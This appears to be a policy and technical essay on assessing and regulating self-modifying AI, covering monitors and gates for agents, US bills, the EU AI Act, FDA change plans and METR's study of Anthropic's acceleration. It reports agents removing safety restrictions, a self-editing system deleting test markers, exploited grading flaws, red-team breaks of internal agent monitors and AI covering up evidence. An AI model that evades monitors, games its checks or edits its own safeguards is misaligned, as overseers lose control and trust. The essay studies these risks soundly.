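Aircraft have the same problem, since switching off the flight computer would not stop a plane from hitting a mountain. Engineers deal with this through run-time assurance, in which a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify flies the aircraft, a monitor watches it, and a simple backup takes over when necessary. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not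 react, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. If the backup needs 300 metres of height to pull out of a dive, a monitor that waits until 200 metres acts too late. The monitor must therefore keep the aircraft within the region from which the backup can save it. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the boundary of that region. They could then retrain the main controller every week without repeating this work, as long as the aircraft itself still flies the same way.

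Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Before training, engineers use a model of the environment to work out which actions could make a violation unavoidable, and the shield blocks those actions. Suppose a warehouse robot at full speed needs two metres to stop. The shield would make it slow down before it comes within two metres of a staircase, however its weights change during training. If a wet floor increases the stopping distance to three metres, the robot could still fall, because the model assumed it could stop in two.

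A test in Scrivens's companion paper shows how much shielding depends on predicting consequences well. He used a version of shielding to judge changes to the simulated robot's weights. When it could run only partial simulations of each change, its false acceptance rates added up to 54. With full simulations they added up to zero, but each decision then took about as much computation as a complete safety check.

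*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to AI agents that use tools. It describes a gate that can allow, block or replace an action before it takes effect. The gate counts as sound only if the resulting actions are safe whatever sequence of actions is proposed, so the definition does not depend on the agent. The gate may also consult judges that score an action between 0 and 1. A company could use a language model to judge whether an email describes the company's code, but the protection would then be only as good as the model's judgement.

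### Harms the monitor cannot recognise

Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor recognises every way to send a message. He warns that some of these may be hidden deep in the system, like the web page requests that could carry the company's code out a few bits at a time. A capable agent that tries many ways to finish a job is more likely than an ordinary program to come across such a route, even if it isn't trying to leak anything.

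Some harms come from actions that the monitor permits. The coding agent might fix a bug in a way that lets attackers into the company's product. Saving the fix is a permitted action, and the damage might appear a year later on a customer's computer. In principle, the violation becomes visible after a finite time. But to prevent the damage, the monitor would have to detect the weakness when the agent saves the fix, which means judging what the code does. This brings back the problem of checking programs before they run.

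Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) studies such failures in agents that edit their own software. It argues that a system's updates are the wrong unit for safety analysis, because one update can alter several parts that affect behaviour in different ways. A gate that gives each update a single verdict can fail to record which lasting changes matter later. A monitor can do better if the combined changes produce an action it can recognise. For example, if two tools together upload the company's code, the code still has to pass through the filter.

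### Changes that reach the gate

Gates and monitors work only if the system they check cannot alter them. Schneider requires that the program be unable to write to the monitor's memory or rules, and that the monitor see every relevant step. Wu and colleagues similarly place the tests, the confirmation data and the budget record in a protected layer. A change to that layer needs its own argument, because certificates issued under the old rules do not cover it.

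Recent systems follow this advice. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent can edit much of its own software, but a fixed core rejects any edit to the core's own files. The core grades the agent's work in a separate sandbox, so the agent can't see the hidden grades or change how they are calculated. It also holds any change that produces a suspiciously large gain until a person has reviewed it. Isolation kept the agent from changing the grading programs, but two of them, which the system's operator had written, had flaws that could be exploited for a full round before anyone fixed them.

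Some systems can change their own gate. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) lets a system edit its evaluator, but only when the evaluator's results disagree with real-world results. It argues that edits that define what counts as correct need different rules from ordinary edits. This approach seems sensible when real-world results are quick and clear, as when a program crashes, but it helps less with a leak that nobody notices.

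*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions written into the software it can edit. The paper puts all its own safeguards in parts the agent cannot modify, but still recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

Each installation has to be checked separately to see whether its gate is really isolated. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, were supposed to be isolated from one another. If 1,000 companies put coding agents behind the same approved monitor, someone has to check in each company that all the traffic passes through it and that the agent can't reach the monitor's settings. This is still far less work than assessing 1,000 new scripts a day, because the check needs repeating only when the network or the agent's access to it changes.

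## What the law should regulate: a class, a design or a planned set of changes

A legislature writes rules for systems it will never inspect, including some that don't exist yet, so it must first decide what the rules apply to. It can regulate a class, for example by banning AI that improves itself. It can regulate each design and require a new assessment whenever the design changes enough. Or it can let a regulator approve a planned set of changes along with the design, so that the system can change within the plan without further approval. Members of the United States Congress have proposed class rules for advanced AI, while the European Union's AI Act mostly regulates systems and models one at a time. The best-developed example of approving planned changes comes from medical device regulation.

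### Three American bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026. The sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has set rules for reviewing it. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

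The bill covers more than superintelligence. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill writing in Reason in November 2026, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, the first of which is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and the company that built it could not use it internally.

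Schlangen found the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once in the bill, with no definition. Yet Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, in Common Dreams, explains the term as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The trait that Schlangen quotes doesn't require that human input be absent, so it also fits a system that speeds up research that people direct.

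Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act was still a plan at the end of September 2026. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a summary he gave CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, as well as models that, on their own, change their main goals or the controls that contain them or shut them down. An agency could approve these activities once the government had safeguards in place, so the ban would work more like a licensing rule than a permanent prohibition.

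Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, weights or training data on request. Developers who released a system without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill defines superintelligence mainly so that officials can judge whether tested systems are approaching it and propose ways to prevent or manage it. It would not ban any system for being superintelligent.

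Self-modification is one part of that definition. An AI counts as superintelligent only if it has all of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

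None of the bills looks close to becoming law. LegisLetter's page on *S. 2938*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, lists no floor debate. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described the Sanders–Casar bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. According to Reason, Casar wants the next Congress to take up a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

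### The definitions on four cases

Four examples make these definitions easier to compare. The bug-fixing agent edits its folder but never its weights. Routine fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, for instance on 5,000 old customer letters so that it answers in a company's house style. Some laboratories have a model that writes most of their code, while staff decide what to build. The last example is a hypothetical successor project with no people in it, where an AI plans the research, trains the next model and decides whether to release it.

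| System | Sanders–Casar trait (AI research) | Khanna's summary | Hawley–Blumenthal definition of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-fixing agent | Depends on the model it runs on | Possibly covered | Not covered |
| Routine fine-tuning | Depends on the model | Not covered | Not covered |
| Model that writes most of a laboratory's code | Covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| Fully automated successor project | Covered | Probably covered | Covered only if the AI has all three characteristics |

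The Sanders–Casar trait depends on what a system can do, whatever its owner uses it for. If the agent that fixes bugs in accounting software runs on a model that could automate AI research, the company may possess a system with the forbidden trait, and fine-tuning the same model on customer letters would be illegal too. An agent on a weaker model could delete its own rule against uploading code without having this trait, because it is no good at AI research. One of the other five traits might still apply.

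The model that writes a laboratory's code fits the trait best. In their release, the sponsors complain that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen infers that the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories are already building, which seems the natural reading. Such a ban isn't obviously a drafting error, since the sponsors want to halt advanced development for a time, but it would go well beyond the process that Casar told reporters he was targeting.

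Small changes of wording also change which systems the main definition covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains. The release that came with the bill covers systems that exceed people across most domains. A model exactly as good as a human professional at most desk work would be a superintelligence under the summary, but not under the release unless it could also disempower humanity. Neither version mentions self-modification.

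Khanna's ban would depend partly on which parts of itself a system changes. It could cover the bug-fixing agent if the agent rewrote its instruction not to upload code, because that instruction is arguably a containment control. If the agent only saved new scripts, whether the ban applied would depend on whether tools that help it write better tools count as recursive self-improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to fall outside the ban, since people decide on the change, but SEAL, which writes its own training material, might not.

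The word "self" could create a loophole in Khanna's bill. When a laboratory's model trains a successor, the old model does not change, so a lawyer could argue that even a fully automated project contains no model that improves itself. The final text would have to mention successors to close this loophole.

The Hawley–Blumenthal definition is narrow because it requires all three characteristics. An automated successor project could fall outside it if its AI surpassed people at AI research but was poor at law, medicine and most other work, even though that AI might soon build one that qualified. The definition probably covers a superintelligence with frozen weights, like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because giving it a folder of instructions to edit would be an easy modification.

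The gaps in this definition matter less than they would in a ban, because the duty to join the testing programme depends on computing power. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations needs testing whether or not it can change itself, and a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ does not, even if an agent built on it repeatedly rewrites its own program. The bill also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer but doesn't define the phrase, so a company that fine-tunes a very large model can't tell from the text whether it would have to take part.

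Officials in the programme would look for some kinds of self-modification, because the bill's list of adverse incidents includes an AI that alters safety constraints without authorisation. But no system would have to pass, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a system that had done badly, unless Congress acted on the results.

### The case for a class rule

The main attraction of a ban is speed. In the release, Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. A pause would take effect as soon as the law did, whereas an agency that judged designs individually would first have to hire staff, gain access to the laboratories and agree on tests while developers carried on working.

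Supporters of a ban also don't need to prove that every member of the class is dangerous, because a small chance of disaster can justify refusing them all if the harm is large enough. The sponsors believe the harm could include human extinction, so they would accept only a very small chance of it. A class rule also applies to systems that a laboratory keeps to itself, without anyone having to find out about each one and schedule a review.

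This reasoning works only if people can tell what is in the class. The sponsors compare their prison terms to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can detect and weigh, but nobody has an agreed measure of "greatly" accelerating research. If AI lets a laboratory's researchers finish their experiments 20% sooner, that probably doesn't count, while finishing in a third of the time probably does. A manager would need to know where the line falls between them, particularly because the criminal penalties, according to Schlangen, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

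Another option is to measure the class before regulating it. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced by Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems research and develop later models on their own. Evaluators could also ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review.

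Those figures would help Congress write a definition that includes a number, but they would not stop a laboratory from doing anything. The power to request them applies to testing agreements between laboratories and the government, so it might not cover a laboratory that has not signed one.

Some people who fear the whole class still welcome a bill that only gathers evidence. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from MIRI, the institute Soares leads, calls the bill an exciting step because it would help the government keep track of a fast-changing field. Someone who believes superintelligence would kill everyone can still think officials need better information before they can enforce a ban on it.

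### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, argued in a November 2026 post on his site Hyperdimensional that debates about recursive self-improvement confuse two things. *Weak recursion* occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Metalsmiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. *Strong recursion* occurs when a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. He says that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

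Ball wrote the post shortly after METR published evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks. He asked who was specifying those tasks. If researchers usually specified them, following goals set by managers, then Anthropic's work was still weak recursion, however fast it had become.

He supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because the same abilities have valuable uses. A model that could help design dangerous chemicals might also find better materials. He also opposes it because every leading company relies on AI for its safety work, including monitoring other AI systems and studying how they work internally. A ban based on the Sanders–Casar trait would probably forbid much of this work, since a system that could automate AI safety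 research could presumably automate other AI research too.

Ball's distinction gives lawmakers a better target than the phrase "greatly accelerate", which describes weak recursion almost by definition. Of the four test cases, only the fully automated successor project is clearly the kind of thing he wants to prevent. However, it is hard to determine where human direction ends.

If ten researchers each spend 40 hours a week reviewing experiments that an AI proposes, and it makes 2,000 proposals a week, they have 12 minutes for each one. In that time, a researcher might notice that a change to the training data removes most examples of a model refusing harmful requests. If the AI later makes 40,000 proposals a week, the same researchers have 36 seconds for each one, enough to read a title and a short summary. A person still approves every experiment, but control has gradually passed to the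 AI.

Ball wants people to stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact", so he would presumably not count the 36-second reviews as control. A regulator would need some way to check whether reviewers are really in control. The approval rate is not much help, because reviewers who accept 99.9% of proposals may be careless, or the proposals may be excellent. Inspectors could learn more by adding some flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

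A statute could also name the decisions that people must make themselves, such as which objective a successor trains on, which safety tests count, and whether to begin a large training run or release the result. Each leaves a record that an auditor can check. But a person's signature on a decision proves very little about who was directing the work if the AI chose the evidence and wrote the report that the person relied on.

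Read literally, strong recursion also includes some very modest systems. The bug-fixing agent plans and writes its own next version without help whenever it saves a script. Ball can't mean to include such an agent, since he thinks strong recursion has never happened. He seems to mean a successor that is a whole new model. A law based on his distinction would have to say so, perhaps by covering only projects that train models above a certain size.

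Weak recursion isn't necessarily safe either. Ball thinks it could make AI improve faster than ever over the coming year or so, and make leading systems riskier in fields such as cryptography and biomedicine. A class rule against strong recursion would therefore do little about some of the dangers he considers closest. He would respond to them with outside evaluators working within the largest companies, disclosure of incidents, strong cybersecurity and regular audits.

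### When a changed system is legally new

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no category for self-modifying AI. Its definition of an AI system allows for adaptation after deployment, but its strictest rules for systems depend on what they are used for. Systems that select job applicants or mark students' exams, for example, count as high-risk. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, the provider carries out the check itself.

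That assessment applies until the system undergoes a *substantial modification*. Article 3 of the Act defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, as if it were a new design.

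Fixing bugs in ordinary software is not on the high-risk list, so the bug-fixing agent would need no conformity assessment however much it rewrote itself. A similar agent might instead rank job applicants and save notes between tasks. A note about how one website formats its CVs probably changes nothing legally important. But a note that people with career gaps rarely get hired might lead the agent to rank them lower, including many women returning from parental leave. This could well affect compliance, and if the provider had not planned for the change, the agent would need a new assessment.

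But the provider has to find out what a note does before it knows whether the law requires an assessment. Engineers who release an update twice a year can manage that, but an agent that saves ten notes a day needs an automatic gate to sort them. Any error in how the gate sorts notes by their effects is also an error about the system's legal status.

Drift is also hard to fit into the definition, which refers to "a change". Fifty notes might each move the rankings too little to matter but together make them unfair. Providers could deal with this by comparing every version with the one they originally assessed, instead of with the version before. The Act also has one rule for systems that keep learning, which requires their designers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later learns from. The agent's low rankings, for example, could affect later data in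 ways that seem to confirm them.

It is less clear who would be responsible. An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, but the Act has no express rule for a modification that the agent makes itself, using the employer's computers and data.

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a threshold based on computing power. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 5,000 letters of about 500 word-pieces each would take roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of that threshold.

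Under the guidelines, a model remains the same model when its original developer trains it further, while a new large training run from scratch produces a new one. This rule seems sensible both for routine fine-tuning, which leaves a model legally the same, and for a fully automated successor project, which produces a new model whether or not people designed it.

Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied became much less likely to refuse to write malicious code after saving strategies from its own work, without any training. By the Commission's measure, the model had not changed. The rules for systems might still apply to such an agent, but the strictest of them would apply only if someone used it for a high-risk purpose.

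Most of the Act's duties for models also begin when a provider places a model on the market. The developer of a very large model must notify the Commission earlier, once it knows the model will pass a threshold of computing power. Otherwise the Act has limited power over a successor that stays inside a laboratory and helps build the next one. The Sanders–Casar bill is much stricter on this point.

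### Approving changes before they happen

Medical regulators had a similar problem with software that manufacturers wanted to keep retraining. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, a federal law has allowed the agency to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it completed in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

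- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. It also states whether the software will make them automatically, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test each change and release it, including the results a change must achieve.
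- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

The description thus limits which designs the system can reach through modification, and each change must pass the protocol before it takes effect. The impact assessment resembles a safety case for the description and protocol together.

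Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, before the law existed, was one of the first devices with a plan of this kind. The software shows a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In one of the studies behind the decision, eight nurses with no expertise in ultrasound scanned patients with its help, and five cardiologists judged the images good enough for diagnosis. The FDA's rule for devices of this type requires a protocol for future changes. The protocol must set out the tests and pass marks for changes within its scope, and state how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

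Approval in advance is reasonable here because cardiologists already know what a good picture of a heart looks like. If the manufacturer retrained the software on 10,000 more scans, it could give the old and new versions to nurses, ask cardiologists to rate the images without knowing which version the nurses had used, and keep the old one if the new one did worse. The retraining might alter millions of weights in ways nobody could have listed in advance, but the task and the standard for a good image would stay the same.

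Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements. The provider of an agent that ranks job applicants would assess its own plan under the Act, whereas the FDA examines manufacturers' plans itself.

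Companies have not yet needed this exemption. The first high-risk duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

### When nobody can list the changes

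The FDA's guidance expects a small number of specific changes that a manufacturer can test. A plan that let the bug-fixing agent write any script that helps it fix bugs would probably be too vague, since its folder can hold more different contents than anyone could list. But a plan could describe the limits on the scripts instead of the scripts themselves:

- **Permitted changes.** The agent may alter anything in its folder. The network filter, the tests and the choice of model are outside the plan.
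- **Protocol.** Each new version takes the same tests as the version that the regulator approved, plus new tasks that tempt it to upload code. If it fails, the company goes back to the approved version.
- **Impact assessment.** Whatever a script does, it can send data out only through the filter, and the filter drops anything addressed outside the company.

This plan works as a safeguard against code leaving the agent's machine for an outside address, even though it names no scripts. It works because, like the proof by invariant, it does not depend on what the scripts contain. The regulator would have to inspect the filter carefully, and inspect it again if the company replaced it.

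Leaving the choice of model out of the plan also helps with the lost backup safeguards that Liu and Long studied. A company would need a new review to switch to a cheaper model, which is when a missing safeguard would begin to matter.

The plan offers much less protection against a bug fix that leaves a weakness in the company's product. No filter can catch that, so the regulator would have to rely on the tests, which can go out of date, as they did when Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the permission rules. A plan therefore needs to end under certain conditions, for example when the agent is given a new kind of task or its access changes.

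It could also expire after a set number of changes. If the regulator accepted a 5% chance of at least one mistake over 1,000 changes and divided it equally, each test could have a 0.005% chance of being wrong. Every new version would then need about 9,900 test jobs without a leak to show that the agent leaked code in fewer than one job in 1,000. That is expensive, but the company would know how much testing was required when it applied, and the regulator would review the whole system again after the thousandth change.

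A fully automated successor project is the hardest case to approve in advance. A heart scanner performs the same task after each update, whereas the project is meant to produce a model that can do things its predecessor could not. The people who write the plan may be unable to name tests for those abilities, or to keep the model behind a filter if they mean to sell it. They could set a ceiling on certain measured abilities and stop the project for a new review when a successor reached it. If progress is fast, every generation might need a review, which would amount to judging each design separately.

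Khanna's proposal could accommodate such plans, because it would let an agency approve activities that the bill otherwise bans. The agency would still have to decide what its approval covered. If it licensed a project to "recursively self-improve" without limiting the changes or reserving certain decisions for people, it would be approving successors that neither it nor the laboratory could describe.

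## How developers assess systems that help build their successors

American and European law does not require AI companies to get approval before using an AI system to help build its successor, so the companies mostly assess this work themselves. They began by testing each new model for certain dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. But a successor also depends on a company's data, computing power, staff and other AI systems, so assessors have started to examine training runs and the whole development process too.

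### Thresholds for a single model

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. The card also states whether the model has crossed any of the capability thresholds that should trigger stronger safeguards under the company's safety policy.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both have thresholds for AI research. In the versions that the companies published in 2025, the definitions were roughly these:

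| Company | Threshold | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or for several months it produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 |
| Anthropic | AI R&D-4 | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
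| Anthropic | AI R&D-5 | The model causes a "dramatic acceleration", so that one year brings as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024 |

OpenAI equates its Critical level with recursive self-improvement. Its policy is to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it placed GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, below its High level for self-improvement.

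In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how it complies with Californian and European law, and confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach. The second framework covers models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. This limit is significant because a model can do a lot of work on its successor before anyone outside the company can use it.

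Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, keeps a roadmap of planned safety work, and gives its chief executive, its board and others a chance to veto major advances. Mowshowitz calls this a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

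Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, rated the risk from automated research as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on it, notes that Anthropic seemed less sure of this than before. Anthropic's best tests built from fixed tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the results to distinguish between them.

Anthropic also tests how well a model could substitute for its own researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. Such scores are hard to compare with a threshold, because a model that could do 63% of a researcher's tasks might still leave research almost as slow as before if the other 37% took most of the time.

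Surveying staff also has problems. Anthropic's first Risk Report relied partly on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

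In a separate survey that month, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed their work. Respondents reported working three times as fast at the median, but said the value of their work had increased by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about past studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

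### Measuring the whole process

METR then tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic as a whole. It worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Much of the report appears in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, surveys, and internal documents on research AI had done on its own. It also interviewed about 15 key staff, but the agreed questions left out the most sensitive topics.

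The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025, and estimated that it rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also considered evidence outside the index and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR adds, in the German text reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that its team still disagreed about the evidence, although most accepted the estimate.

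A laboratory can also speed up by increasing its computing power more quickly, but METR was confident that this did not explain the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

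A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives one reason for the gap. If a researcher spends half their time writing code and half on work that AI cannot speed up, they could finish at most twice as many projects even if the coding took no time.

The result depends heavily on models the public cannot use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated a speedup of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

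METR listed reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks that a program or another model can easily check, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's early progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated growth in a model's real-world effects.

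### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR reviewed public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

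After reading her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to the study on 5 November in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but left the threshold question to a report he promised for the coming weeks.

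The size of the speedup depends partly on what we compare the current rate of research with. METR's headline figure compares it with the past rate, while Anthropic's August statement compared it with the rate research would have now without AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then be making research about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be.

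The same calculation gives about 1.2 times with METR's lower figure of 1.3, and about 2.1 times with its higher figure of 3. On this evidence, Anthropic could be above or below a threshold of a doubling due to AI.

The 2025 definition differs from METR's measure in other ways. Its baseline was average progress from 2018 to 2024, and it measured effective computing power, which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. A doubling on a benchmark index since 2025 may therefore not be a doubling under that definition.

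Cotra's reading still seems reasonable for a threshold meant to give warning. A company that falls below the threshold only because of which baseline it chose is close enough to need the stronger safeguards.

### What a measure of speed leaves out

None of these figures measures whether the next model will be safe. A laboratory could double its rate of progress while its models still refused harmful requests as reliably as before, and METR's study would detect only the change in speed. If progress stayed at the same pace while the laboratory's AI gradually removed examples of refusals from the training data, the study would detect no change.

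Faster development leaves less time for safety checks. Suppose a safety team needs three months to study each generation of models, and a new generation arrives every six months. If the pace doubles to one every three months, the team has no time to fix what it finds before the next generation arrives. If the pace doubles again, the team will still be studying models that the laboratory has already replaced.

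The study gives limited information about who directs the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and contributes little entirely by itself, which is still what Ball calls weak recursion. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

It found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident. Mowshowitz writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's estimate of speed cannot support that forecast on its own, because a laboratory could work twice as fast while people still made every important decision.

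A laboratory that gives AI agents access to its research takes on a security risk. Sarma and colleagues warn that these agents already have the same kind of access to sensitive code, data and models as an employee. An attacker who took control of one could subtly influence how the laboratory develops future systems. The attacker might need to alter only a few thousand training examples, and the resulting model could still do well on every benchmark in the index.

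### Letting a training run continue

Some dangers arise during training, before there is a finished model to assess. In many training runs, developers now give the model tools and have it practise tasks in simulated workplaces, and it could cause harm while practising. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, about applying safety cases to training.

Here is how a case for an invented run might work. A laboratory is training a model to do AI research, and wants to show that it can safely continue for another week. It would need to support at least these claims:

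- The model cannot reach any system outside the training environment.
- If it tries to, the monitoring will alert someone who can stop the run in time.
- The latest checkpoint shows no new ability or tendency that would undermine the first two claims.
- Nothing the model is likely to learn in the coming week would undermine them either.

The laboratory can support the first claim by attacking its own environment, and the third by testing the checkpoint. The fourth is the hardest because it concerns a model that does not exist yet. Engineers could estimate how quickly abilities have been growing and leave a margin, but a sudden jump could exceed it. Limiting the claim to one week helps because the forecast covers less change and the laboratory has to make the case again with a new checkpoint.

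Evidence about the second claim is not very reassuring. METR reports that in October 2026, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several. These exercises are useful because the company can fix the vulnerabilities they reveal, but a safety case shouldn't depend on the attackers having found them all.

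Monitoring records also need protection. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools for observing those systems as critical to security. In a small earlier example, the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the markers that a test relied on.

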